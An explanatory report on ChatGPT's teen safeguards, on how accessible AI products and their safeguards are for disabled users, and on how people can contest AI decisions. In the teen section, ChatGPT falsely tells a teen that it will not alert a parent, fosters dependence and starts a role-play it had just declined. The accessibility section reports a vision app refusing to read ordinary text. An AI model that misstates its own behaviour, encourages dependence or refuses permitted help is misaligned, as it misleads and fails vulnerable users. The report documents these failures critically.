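OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed that users under 18 saw more hotline resources during the test period. Fried's report gives no figures for this. The number of hotlines shown can rise even if a smaller share of the conversations that need one receive it. If 1,000 teenage conversations needed a hotline before the launch and 2,000 did afterwards, the number shown would rise from 330 to 460 even if the rate fell from 33% to 23%. To settle the dispute, OpenAI would have to publish how many conversations warranted a referral and how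 many received one.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users of all ages had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company wrote the rules and software graded the answers, so these results are not comparable with the psychiatrists' judgements.

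Other companies' chatbots have this problem too. Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had become better at handling explicit messages about suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

### Friend-like talk

ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when testers brought up a relationship indirectly. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as though it were the tester's partner. It also said it would not act out a scene in which someone threatened to harm themselves with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence.

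OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Institute tested this with 168 prompts on two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and the other to a 17-year-old. Most answers were essentially the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour, and when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to it too much, its reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me."

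The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who was not involved in the research, told NPR that humanlike language is unhelpful for children and probably for adults too. The Institute also objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" in conversations about mental health. This standard is more debatable than a ban on romance, because a teenager who has just disclosed self-harm might take a colder reply as rejection. The tests did not compare how teenagers responded to warmer and colder wording.

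### Break reminders and time limits

OpenAI promised teenagers more frequent break reminders in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). Testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats.

The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject might never see a reminder. These tests measured only whether reminders appeared. To find out whether they help, OpenAI could show them to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users and compare how long each half stays on ChatGPT, though a user who leaves may open another app.

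Quiet Hours closed ChatGPT as promised, but a teenager could get back in by changing the time zone on their device. Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, were easier to avoid. When testers deleted the "@study" tag from a message, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

OpenAI told Fried that this was intentional, and that it had designed Study Hours as a flexible default instead of a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. The feature works as OpenAI describes it, but a parent who reads "parental control" may reasonably expect more.

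### What test accounts cannot show

The Institute's tests, in which adults posed as teenagers, show whether several safeguards operate, such as whether a hotline number appears on the screen. They do not show whether teenagers call the number, whether anyone answers, or whether the safeguards otherwise change what teenagers do or reduce self-harm.

An alert that counts as a success in the test could cause harm in real life. One of the invented teenagers is 14 and lives with an abusive father. During the test, she wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert might have put her in more danger if her father were the linked parent.

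Alerts could also discourage teenagers from asking for help. Suppose 1,000 teenagers with linked accounts would tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and the system alerts parents in 60% of cases, or 600 in total. If 300 of the teenagers stay silent because they know about the alerts, the total falls to 420, and those 300 also miss any advice to call a hotline. The alerts may still be worthwhile if parents can do much more than a chatbot, but no test has measured how many teenagers stay silent because of them. Some teenagers may instead unlink their account, log out or use another chatbot.

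Concealing the alerts would be worse. On one linked account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact a parent, although alerts were on. A teenager who believes this and is then confronted by a parent may not confide in anyone again. OpenAI tries to limit the intrusion by keeping alerts narrow and sharing only what a parent needs to support the teenager. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that alerts about violence are not meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

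A company could study these effects by introducing alerts gradually, in a random order, and asking families what happened next. The study would need clinicians to oversee it and a way to exclude homes where an alert would be dangerous.

### Bans, age checks and new laws

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, took a stricter approach. In November 2025, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters and offered them other features, such as interactive stories. The company no longer has to detect every crisis in teenagers' open-ended chats, provided it can tell who is under 18, but teenagers who used the chats safely have lost them too.

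California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots without banning them for minors. As passed, it requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, including referral to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. Because the duties specific to minors depend on knowing a user's age, a company that fails to recognise a minor may avoid those duties.

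More states are following. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. Sixteen states had passed laws by the end of July. The report argues against rules that cover only products sold as companions, since people also seek emotional support from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It recommends targeting features that carry emotional risks, such as flattery and designs that prolong conversations, and protecting adults as well as minors.

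JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular features cause harm across the population. It still favours legislation, partly because companies' voluntary promises about social media largely failed, and partly because mandatory disclosure would produce the missing evidence.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, wants narrower rules. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits, arguing that they inconvenience adults, force companies to collect more personal data and cut children off from useful tools. It supports rules on conversations about suicide, better parental controls and more research. OpenAI also argues for access, reporting that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week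 for learning, information, skills or productivity. That figure doesn't show how many also use it for emotional support.

Ambrose proposes replacing age checks with a "child flag" that a parent can switch on once in a device's settings. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Adults would not have to take selfies to prove their age, and a prediction system could not mistake them for children. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on, the same weakness that Torney and Radesky see in parental controls.

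The Youth AI Safety Institute would put the burden on adults instead. It wants OpenAI to treat everyone as underage until it verifies that they are adults, and to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT for now. This would protect children whose parents do nothing, but adults would have to prove their age to use the ordinary version. It could also push some teenagers towards chatbots with fewer safeguards. The choice depends partly on how many parents would switch on a flag and how many teenagers would move elsewhere, and neither side estimates either number.

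SB 243 may help fill another gap in the evidence by requiring companies, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret unless they also report how many conversations needed a referral.

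## Do AI products and their safeguards work for disabled users?

A blind teenager will miss a crisis hotline number if her screen reader, the software that reads the screen aloud, skips it. In a 2025 audit of web chatbots, more than 80% had at least one critical accessibility problem. Even when the interface works, blind people often cannot check an AI's description of an image, and speech recognition gets more than half the words wrong for people with severe speech impairments.

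### Access to the product and access to its safeguards

Disabled people need to be able to use both an AI product and its safeguards. Warnings, approval prompts, report buttons and appeals have to reach them in the same form as the rest of the product. A voice assistant doesn't meet this need if it answers a blind user aloud but shows its approval prompts only on a phone screen.

The table gives an invented example of a lost safeguard for each way of using a product.

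| Way of using the product | What the product has to do | How a safeguard could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Label its buttons and announce new text | A warning consists only of a colour |
| Speech | Recognise the user's voice | The product mishears "no" in reply to an approval prompt |
| Captions | Show spoken replies as text | The captions omit a spoken warning |
| Sign language | Offer important content in sign | The appeal instructions exist only in complicated written English |
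| Plain language | Use short, literal sentences | A privacy notice uses legal terms |

Much of the guidance on plain language is advice to designers. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) summarises two reviews of chatbot accessibility, which recommend straightforward, literal wording, help with navigation, keyboard shortcuts and fewer distractions. These proposals are sensible, but they are not evidence that people understand a warning better or make fewer mistakes when a company adopts them.

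### One answer through a screen reader

Suppose the woman with high potassium is blind. She photographs the box of her blood-pressure tablets and asks a chatbot what dose is printed on it.

A sighted user sees moving dots while the chatbot works, then words appearing line by line. A screen reader announces these changes automatically only if the developer has marked that part of the page as a live region. Otherwise, a user who relies on the screen reader hears nothing and cannot tell whether the chatbot is still working, has finished or has crashed.

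She may also hear only part of the answer. *Designing AI for Real Users* (Puri and Dixon, 2026) describes a persistent fault in Microsoft's Windows Copilot that made screen readers announce only part of a response, with speech that differed from the visible chat. If her answer ends with "but the photo is blurred, so check with a pharmacist", she could hear the dose and miss the warning.

A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes may be just as easy to miss. A sighted user can glance at it under the text box while typing, but a screen reader goes through a page one item at a time, so a blind user may never reach it. Coloured highlighting behind a doubtful dose gives her no information unless the developer adds the same signal in text.

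If an agent then offers to order more tablets, the approval prompt may open in a window she cannot reach with her keyboard. If the developer has not labelled the thumbs-down icon, her screen reader may announce it only as "button", so she would not know she could use it to report a wrong dose.

Developers can prevent most of these failures. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a research chatbot that the team refined with a blind co-author. The chatbot announces "AI is thinking", reads out replies as they arrive, and puts "You said" or "Assistant said" before each message. Each message is also a heading, so users can jump between messages, and the page keeps their place when new text appears. The description does not show how many more warnings people notice as a result.

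### Checking a description without seeing the image

An AI that describes photographs can give blind people information they would otherwise have to ask someone else for. But its mistakes are hard for them to catch, because the best way to check a description is to look at the photograph.

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each in late 2024. Participants took photographs with an app built on GPT-4o, received a one-sentence description of each, and could then ask questions. Of the initial descriptions, 92% contained no errors.

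The answers to questions were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from their photographs. The app gave false information in 122 cases (22%) and refused to answer in 59 (11%). It did worst on questions that required reading text or graphics, giving false information in 54 of the 118 it answered (46%). Many of these mistakes, such as a wrong cooking time or confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg of a medicine, were hard to notice.

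Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came when someone noticed a mistake straight away. When one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, the app said none was visible, but a friend could see it. Ratings like these therefore depend on which errors users discover, and a company that relied on them would miss undetected errors, such as a wrong dose.

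The app also refused to answer 28 questions about text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. Guardrails meant to protect privacy can reduce it, because a blind person who cannot get an AI to read a letter may have to show it to a neighbour. The refusals were also inconsistent, as the app transcribed one participant's letter about his salary in full but repeatedly refused another's questions about gender or eye colour. The app tended to answer confidently when text was too blurred to read, although a refusal would have been useful.

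All the participants were experienced with such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on this one. Newer models may read labels more accurately than GPT-4o did, but that does not make the remaining errors easier for a blind person to detect.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports that blind people check AI-generated image descriptions by retaking the photograph, comparing several apps, using their other senses, or asking a sighted person when the stakes are high. These checks take time and do not always work. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an app's mistakes in identifying food, possibly because many of the packages were similar in shape and size.

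Even the blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found it tiring to look for AI errors with a screen reader, and sometimes impossible, for example in descriptions of technical images. One worried that missing an error would make him "look stupid" to sighted colleagues.

Blind users can discover by touch that an instruction is false, but often only after wasted effort. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) tested product manuals that an AI had rewritten for blind users. Some instructions referred to clicks that never came or parts that did not exist, so participants kept searching for them. Wrong steps in a procedure often blocked progress until someone corrected several of them. When the AI answered about a different step from the one they had asked about, participants usually noticed and asked again.

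### Comparing several descriptions

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automates one of these checks. It has three AI models each describe the same image three times, then combines the nine descriptions and lists where they agree and disagree. The team tested it with 15 blind and low-vision people, who looked for unreliable claims about nine difficult images. Each person used three displays, each for three of the images.

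| Display | Claims flagged per image | Correct flags in total | False alarms in total | Perceived reliability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.8 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.8 |
| Combined description and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.9 |

The totals leave out flags for opinions and irrelevant comments. With the combined display, people flagged about five times as many claims as with one description. False alarms rose from 5 to 13, but their share of the flags in the table fell from 22% to 13%.

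The fivefold increase overstates the benefit because it counts the errors people flagged, not the share they caught, and nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The researchers also chose ambiguous images and asked people to look for problems, which users in a hurry may not do. If all three models misread a dose in the same way, their agreement would make the mistake more convincing.

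Still, comparing descriptions gave people a better basis for flagging claims. With a single description, people most often flagged a claim because it lacked detail, although detail is not a reliable sign of accuracy. With several descriptions, they flagged nearly all claims because of inconsistencies.

There is less evidence for other aids. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study of ImageExplorer, which lets people explore an image by touch in several layers. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when using it than when reading AI captions. Source references, which help some sighted users avoid relying too much on AI, may not be practical for blind readers. The prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the parts it used, but the paper acknowledges that reopening the original PDF or a data file may not be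 a workable way for a blind person to check the answer.

### Who speech recognition misunderstands

Speech lets people use a product without seeing a screen or handling a keyboard. For some people with motor impairments, it is the only practical way. Researchers usually measure recognition by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) ÷ words actually spoken

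The average word error rate does not measure how often a mistake changes what an agent does. If someone says "Do not send my results" and the system misses "not", one error in five words gives a rate of 20% and reverses the instruction. If the system instead writes "the results" for "my results", the rate is also 20%, but the instruction not to send them is still clear.

Speech recognition error rates also differ by race. In 2020, researchers tested five commercial systems on US speakers and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found a gap in patients' conversations with nurses at home. With one Amazon service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A Black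 patient with a speech impairment may therefore face errors related to both race and disability.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately six services transcribed people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can make it hard to speak or write. Error rates were 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia. Rev AI did best, with error rates of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for people without it, and Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The transcripts date from October 2023, so these figures do not describe the services' current versions.

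The result also depends on what counts as a correct transcript. Some people want a system to remove their repetitions and filler words, while others may want every word kept. Mei and colleagues recommend that auditors ask the affected community and test several definitions, because using only one can hide differences between services.

A more recent test covered dysarthria, which is slurred, slow or imprecise speech caused by a neurological condition. For *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) ran recordings of eight people through eight commercial services in September 2025.

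| Severity | Speakers | Error rate of best service | Error rate of worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

Most of the services worked well for the two people with mild dysarthria, but none was dependable for those with severe dysarthria. Within the severe group, one person's average error rate was 49% and another's was 78%. The sample is too small to give a typical error rate for people with the condition.

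Simple instructions helped OpenAI's models transcribe dysarthric speech but gave Google's Gemini models no consistent benefit. When Alsayegh and Masood told GPT-4o to transcribe the English speech word for word, its error rate for severe dysarthria fell from 60% to about 53%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages.

The researchers excluded recordings of fewer than three words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop". People would use these words to answer an approval prompt or interrupt an agent, so the test did not measure whether these safeguards work by voice. Until a product has passed a test that includes these short replies, a safer design would treat an unclear reply as "no" and let the user answer another way, such as with a switch or a large button.

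### Invented words in transcripts

A speech recognition system can also produce sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people with and without aphasia. The transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%) contained made-up text.

About 38% of the passages Whisper invented contained something harmful, such as violence, a false relationship or a made-up health condition. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. In a medical record or a courtroom transcript, a reader might attribute those words to the speaker.

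The team searched for invented text by transcribing each recording twice, comparing the transcripts, and checking the results by hand. This method could have missed a sentence that Whisper invented both times, so the true rate may be higher than 1.4%. Invented text was more common in recordings with a larger share of silence. Long pauses are a common symptom of aphasia, so people who need more time to find a word face a greater risk of having invented text in their transcripts.

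The problem continued after the 2023 version. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later model, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The test shows that silence or background noise can still trigger false text, but it does not measure how often the model invents words in conversations.

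Developers can reduce these errors. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that invented no harmful text on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified. It repeated itself on 10 of them, and the team removed the repetitions by deleting words timed at less than a twentieth of a second.

Users get some protection if they can see and correct a transcript before the product acts on it, but some benefit less than others. A person with aphasia may also have difficulty reading or typing, and a blind person needs the product to read the transcript aloud. Invented text can also cause errors in a guardrail that checks the transcript, because the check would include words the user never said.

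### Older adults with cognitive impairment

Limiting what an AI can do may protect people who have difficulty judging its advice, but it can also take away decisions they are able to make. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this conflict in a study of 45 people with cognitive impairment, which affects abilities such as memory, attention and judgement. Twenty-two had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. They used products such as medical question-answering assistants, memory training, health apps and companion chatbots.

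The researchers interviewed 31 of the participants directly. Doctors or relatives spoke for the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment. The researchers used the interviews to identify five mechanisms that shape how these products work.

| Mechanism | Example from the interviews | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | The AI gives only general health information and recommends a doctor | The user cannot get a simple answer |
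| Human oversight embedding | A relative must confirm a change to a reminder | The user loses a decision they could make |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | The AI asks questions that help the user remember where a medicine is | The questions become tiring |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | The AI ends a long chat and suggests another activity | The user loses company they value |
| Risk transparency and control | A notice explains that the product is recording | The user becomes anxious or does not understand |

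Only the third mechanism mainly supports the user's own thinking. The other four reduce risk by limiting the AI, involving someone else or controlling how people use the product. Many participants saw benefits in them. One man with mild impairment trusted a system more because it did not give a definite cause for his dizziness. A doctor welcomed an AI that flagged uncertain answers.

The same man objected when a system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. Another participant tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app required a second person's face to accept the change. A third complained that the extra steps, limits and confirmations had become a barrier to tasks she could once complete alone. Almost everyone with mild impairment described similar tensions.

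People with severe impairment appeared to have fewer complaints, but this does not show that the restrictions suited them. They used the products less often, caregivers often handled the difficult steps, and some users may have been unable to recognise or express a problem. A caregiver's satisfaction is also a poor substitute for the user's, because the user can dislike a restriction that makes supervision easier.

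People with moderate impairment also differed in their preferences. One man said that limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. Meng and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the protection to the person and the decision, explaining why a check is needed, and letting users identify choices they can make alone. A product might let someone change a meal reminder freely but ask for a second opinion before they change a medicine dose.

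They also suggest that products could adjust automatically when slow replies or signs of frustration indicate that a user is tired. This would require close monitoring of the user, and the system could mistake a slow typist for someone who cannot decide. The study did not test these designs or measure harm, so it does not show whether a relative's approval prevents mistakes often enough to justify the loss of independence.

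### Accessibility standards and audits

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main technical standard for accessible websites. Under their four principles, people must be able to perceive the content, operate the controls and understand both, and the code must work reliably with assistive technology such as screen readers. In a chatbot, this means readable contrast, labelled buttons and controls that work from a keyboard.

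Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025), in *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, used automatic tools and some manual inspection to check 106 chatbots, including some with their own page and some built into another website. More than 80% had at least one critical accessibility problem. The worst faults, such as pop-up windows that screen reader or keyboard users cannot operate, could make a chatbot unusable.

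The team also reports a figure of 45% for missing page structure or wrongly coded roles (a role identifies an item as a button or a menu, for example). The paper describes this figure once as a share of chatbots and once as a share of problems, so it is unclear what the 45% measures.

The same chatbots averaged about 87 out of 100 on automatic accessibility scores. A chatbot can therefore score well and still have a serious fault. Rajmohan and colleagues did not watch disabled people use the chatbots, so they could not measure how many could complete a task. They also did not report separate results for approval prompts, report buttons or appeals.

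WCAG covers the interface, not the quality of an AI's answers. A chatbot can meet the technical requirements and still give a blind user the wrong medication dose. Compliance also doesn't show that speech recognition works for someone with dysarthria, or that a person with memory problems can follow a long exchange.

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many digital products and services in the European Union, including online shops, to be accessible. Puri and Dixon explain that it applies to digital services generally and has no separate regime for AI. An online shop's chatbot may therefore fall under it, but guidance on systems that generate or adapt their content is still developing. Article 50 of the AI Act fills a small part of this gap by requiring the notices it mandates, such as "this is AI", to meet applicable accessibility rules.

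Puri and Dixon of Intertek, which sells testing and assurance services, argue that businesses often buy chatbots without requiring accessibility in the contract. They propose testing whether disabled users can perceive explanations, operate consent controls, override defaults and ask for a human. Companies could also compare how often people with different abilities complete the same task. Puri and Dixon present no trial of this approach.

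Such a test would have to report results for each group separately, because an overall average can hide failures among screen-reader users, just as it can hide guardrail errors in less common languages. Complaints might not reveal these failures either, because someone who cannot use the approval prompt may also be unable to use the feedback form.

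## How can someone contest an AI decision, and how often does it work?

Contestability is the ability to have an AI decision reconsidered, and appeals are one way to provide it. Someone who can't use an appeal form may lose an account, a loan or a medical treatment, whereas someone who can't use a feedback form loses only a chance to complain. People in the European Union have a legal right to contest some fully automated decisions, but the explanations they usually get rarely prove that a decision was wrong. Few people appeal, and success rates vary widely. In the first half of 2026, the number of account bans Anthropic reversed was about 11% of the number of appeals it received, up from 3% in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

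### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a man in Germany. The bank's records give his income as €2,100 a month, but he earns €2,600.

| Statement | Type | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income and your existing debts counted most" | Explanation | Understand the refusal |
| "You would qualify if you earned €400 more a month" | Recourse | Earn more and apply again |
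| "You used the wrong income" | Challenge | Ask the bank to correct the figure and decide again |

Recourse is what a person can change about their own situation to get a different decision next time, assuming the refusal was right. A challenge seeks to change a decision that has already been made, on the grounds that it was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a man and advises him to reach an income of €2,500, which he already has. If he follows that advice, he will look for a better job instead of challenging the refusal.

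The advice can still help him challenge the decision, because it reveals that the bank thinks he earns less than he does. But the facts that matter for recourse often differ from those that matter for a challenge. For example, he can't act on advice to become younger, but evidence that the bank refused him because of his age could be a strong reason to challenge the decision.

The bank loses nothing by advising him to earn more, but evidence of its own mistake could cost it money or expose it to a lawsuit.

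### What a challenge needs

A right to object is worth little if any of six practical conditions is missing.

| Condition | For the loan applicant | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The bank tells him that an AI system refused him | He may not know there is an automated decision to challenge |
| Relevant information | He sees the income the bank used | He cannot find the mistake |
| A route | He can send his payslips to a working address or form | He has evidence but nowhere to send it |
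| A reviewer with power to reverse | An employee can approve the loan | The employee can only repeat the computer's answer |
| A deadline | He gets an answer within two weeks | He wins after losing the flat he wanted to buy |
| A remedy | The bank approves the loan and corrects his record | His next application fails for the same reason |

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends similar protections, including impartial review, published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. For example, if a software fault recorded the wrong income for 500 customers, correcting one customer's record would leave the other 499 wrong.

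Abiri's main concern is whether people accept an AI system's authority as rightful. Research on procedural justice has found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. But a courteous appeals process could also make people more willing to accept a wrong decision, so a satisfaction survey cannot show that the process corrects errors.

The condition about the reviewer is probably the hardest to check from outside the bank. An employee who sees the AI's refusal first may defer to it, much as people accepted wrong chatbot answers in the experiments on explanations. The bank could reduce this risk by having the employee assess the payslips before seeing the AI's result.

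### How much should be open to challenge?

Researchers disagree about how far contestability extends. Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), want AI systems to stay open to human intervention from design through everyday use. Their definition covers illegitimate and unaccountable decision-making as well as individual mistakes. On this view, the applicant could object to the bank's use of AI, or to a rule that refuses anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying.

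Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer a much narrower definition. For them, contestability means giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision about them be revoked. This includes demands to review, correct or rerun the decision. They treat whether the bank should use the system at all as a separate question, which they call justification.

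Their reason is that the two questions need different evidence from different people. The bank should have to show that its model is reliable, and experts can test the model's accuracy on thousands of past loans. An applicant cannot run those tests. He has to find the mistake in his own case, so he needs information about that case.

The narrow definition would let a bank keep correcting individual records without ever reconsidering an unfair rule. It also puts little emphasis on the route for contesting a decision, the reviewer and the deadline, although information is of little use without them. The broad definition would let a bank call its system contestable because it consulted the public on the design, even if no refused applicant could get a decision reversed.

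Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. They adopt the lower standard, under which the applicant needs to show only a serious possibility of error. This matters because the bank usually holds the evidence that would show whether the decision was wrong.

Some errors can't be detected from one person's case. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, with a French algorithm that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud as a case study. They distinguish challenges in court from those made elsewhere, and individual challenges from collective ones. A single mother whom the algorithm flags cannot tell whether it flags single mothers unusually often, but an association that compares 1,000 cases might. The experts also warned that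 explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind the system conflicts with people's rights.

Appeal statistics measure contestability only in the narrow sense of getting an individual decision reversed, and don't show whether anyone managed to change a rule.

### What common explanations can prove

Many researchers have argued that better explanations would let people contest AI decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, tested this claim with mathematical proofs. They begin by separating three decisions that the bank could make:

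- **With perfect foresight:** lend if the applicant will in fact repay.
- **With the best use of the available facts:** lend if p(x) > τ. Here x stands for the applicant's true characteristics, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those characteristics repays, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
- **In practice:** lend if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability, and x̃ is the data the bank holds, which may be wrong.

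Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is below 0.8. If an applicant's real probability is 0.85 but the model estimates 0.70, the estimate is wrong and the bank should have lent him the money. If his real probability is 0.70, the bank applied its rule correctly, even though 70 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. An applicant can therefore be right that he would have repaid without being able to show that the bank made a mistake.

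The team then combined each of three popular kinds of explanation with a common-sense rule, assumed the rule was correct, and worked out what would follow if the two conflicted.

| Explanation | What it reveals | Common-sense rule | What a conflict proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A small change that would have reversed the decision | Very similar people should get the same decision | At least one decision in similar cases is wrong |
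| LIME | Whether each fact raises or lowers the model's estimate in similar cases | A higher income should not count against anyone | At least one estimate in similar cases is wrong |
| Anchors | A set of facts that almost always leads to the same decision in similar cases | Certain facts should be enough for approval | At least one decision in similar cases is wrong |

None of these conflicts proves that the applicant's own decision was wrong. In one example, a model that researchers trained on 1,000 German credit records refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Borrowing more should not make someone a safer customer, but the bank could reply that it should have refused both amounts.

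A simplified example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows how this can happen. Let x be an applicant's real probability of repayment, and let the approval threshold be 0.5. A faulty model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. It gives an applicant at 0.20 an estimate of 0.40 and refuses him. It gives a very similar applicant at 0.26 an estimate of 0.52 and approves her. The contrast proves that the model made a mistake, but the mistake was approving her. Both applicants' real probabilities are below the threshold, so finding the fault gives the first applicant no claim to a loan.

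LIME can prove even less. In the same model, an applicant with a real probability of 0.60 gets an estimate of 0.80, and one with a real probability of 0.65 gets 0.70. The estimate falls when it should rise, yet the bank correctly approves both applicants.

These are best cases for explanations because the common-sense rule is assumed to hold, and in reality it may not. For instance, a bank can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract.

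The proofs establish what such conflicts can show, but they don't measure how often real banks make these mistakes. The model that favored the larger loan was intentionally poor. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%, because 700 of the 1,000 records were good risks.

The result also concerns accuracy, not discrimination. Huang and Grote point out that an explanation can reveal an unacceptable reason for a decision. A rejected job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she were white has strong grounds for a challenge, without having to prove that she would have done the job well. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside.

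Finding the relevant explanation is still difficult. A hiring model might reject a Black woman but accept her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her gender would not change the decision. An employer that tests one characteristic at a time would miss this. If each characteristic has one alternative, there are seven combinations to check for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which explanation to disclose can also pick a harmless one, such as a lack of experience.

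Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a trained case worker. The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited access could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. They did not test the proposal, and case workers would make appeals more expensive.

### Evidence that can change a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence they believe can justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. If the applicant proves that he earns €2,600, and the bank's model approves him at that income, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without questioning its model. If the model still refuses him, the error didn't affect the decision.

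When a decision relies on incorrect records, showing people those records works better than explaining the model. Huang and Grote describe a bank that rejects a mortgage applicant because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high. A counterfactual explanation would reveal an outdated record only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could instead ask her to check the figures, and rerun the application if any are wrong.

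People can also contest a decision with evidence that wasn't in the model's input. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. A student flagged for cheating by software might have handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The bank or school usually has no model that can evaluate this evidence, so a person has to do it.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that, for ideal predictions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof holds for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. For example, if a bank lends only to applicants with more than an 80% chance of repaying, it approves everyone in a group with an 85% chance and is wrong about the 15% who default. If new evidence splits the group into halves with chances of 95% and 75%, the bank refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and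 is wrong about 40% of the whole group. The extra evidence still serves the bank's aims, since a threshold of 80% implies that it considers a default four times as costly as turning away a good customer.

People who appeal also choose what to submit. The applicant will send his new contract but probably not a letter warning that he may be made redundant. So a reviewer needs to check the evidence and may have to ask for more.

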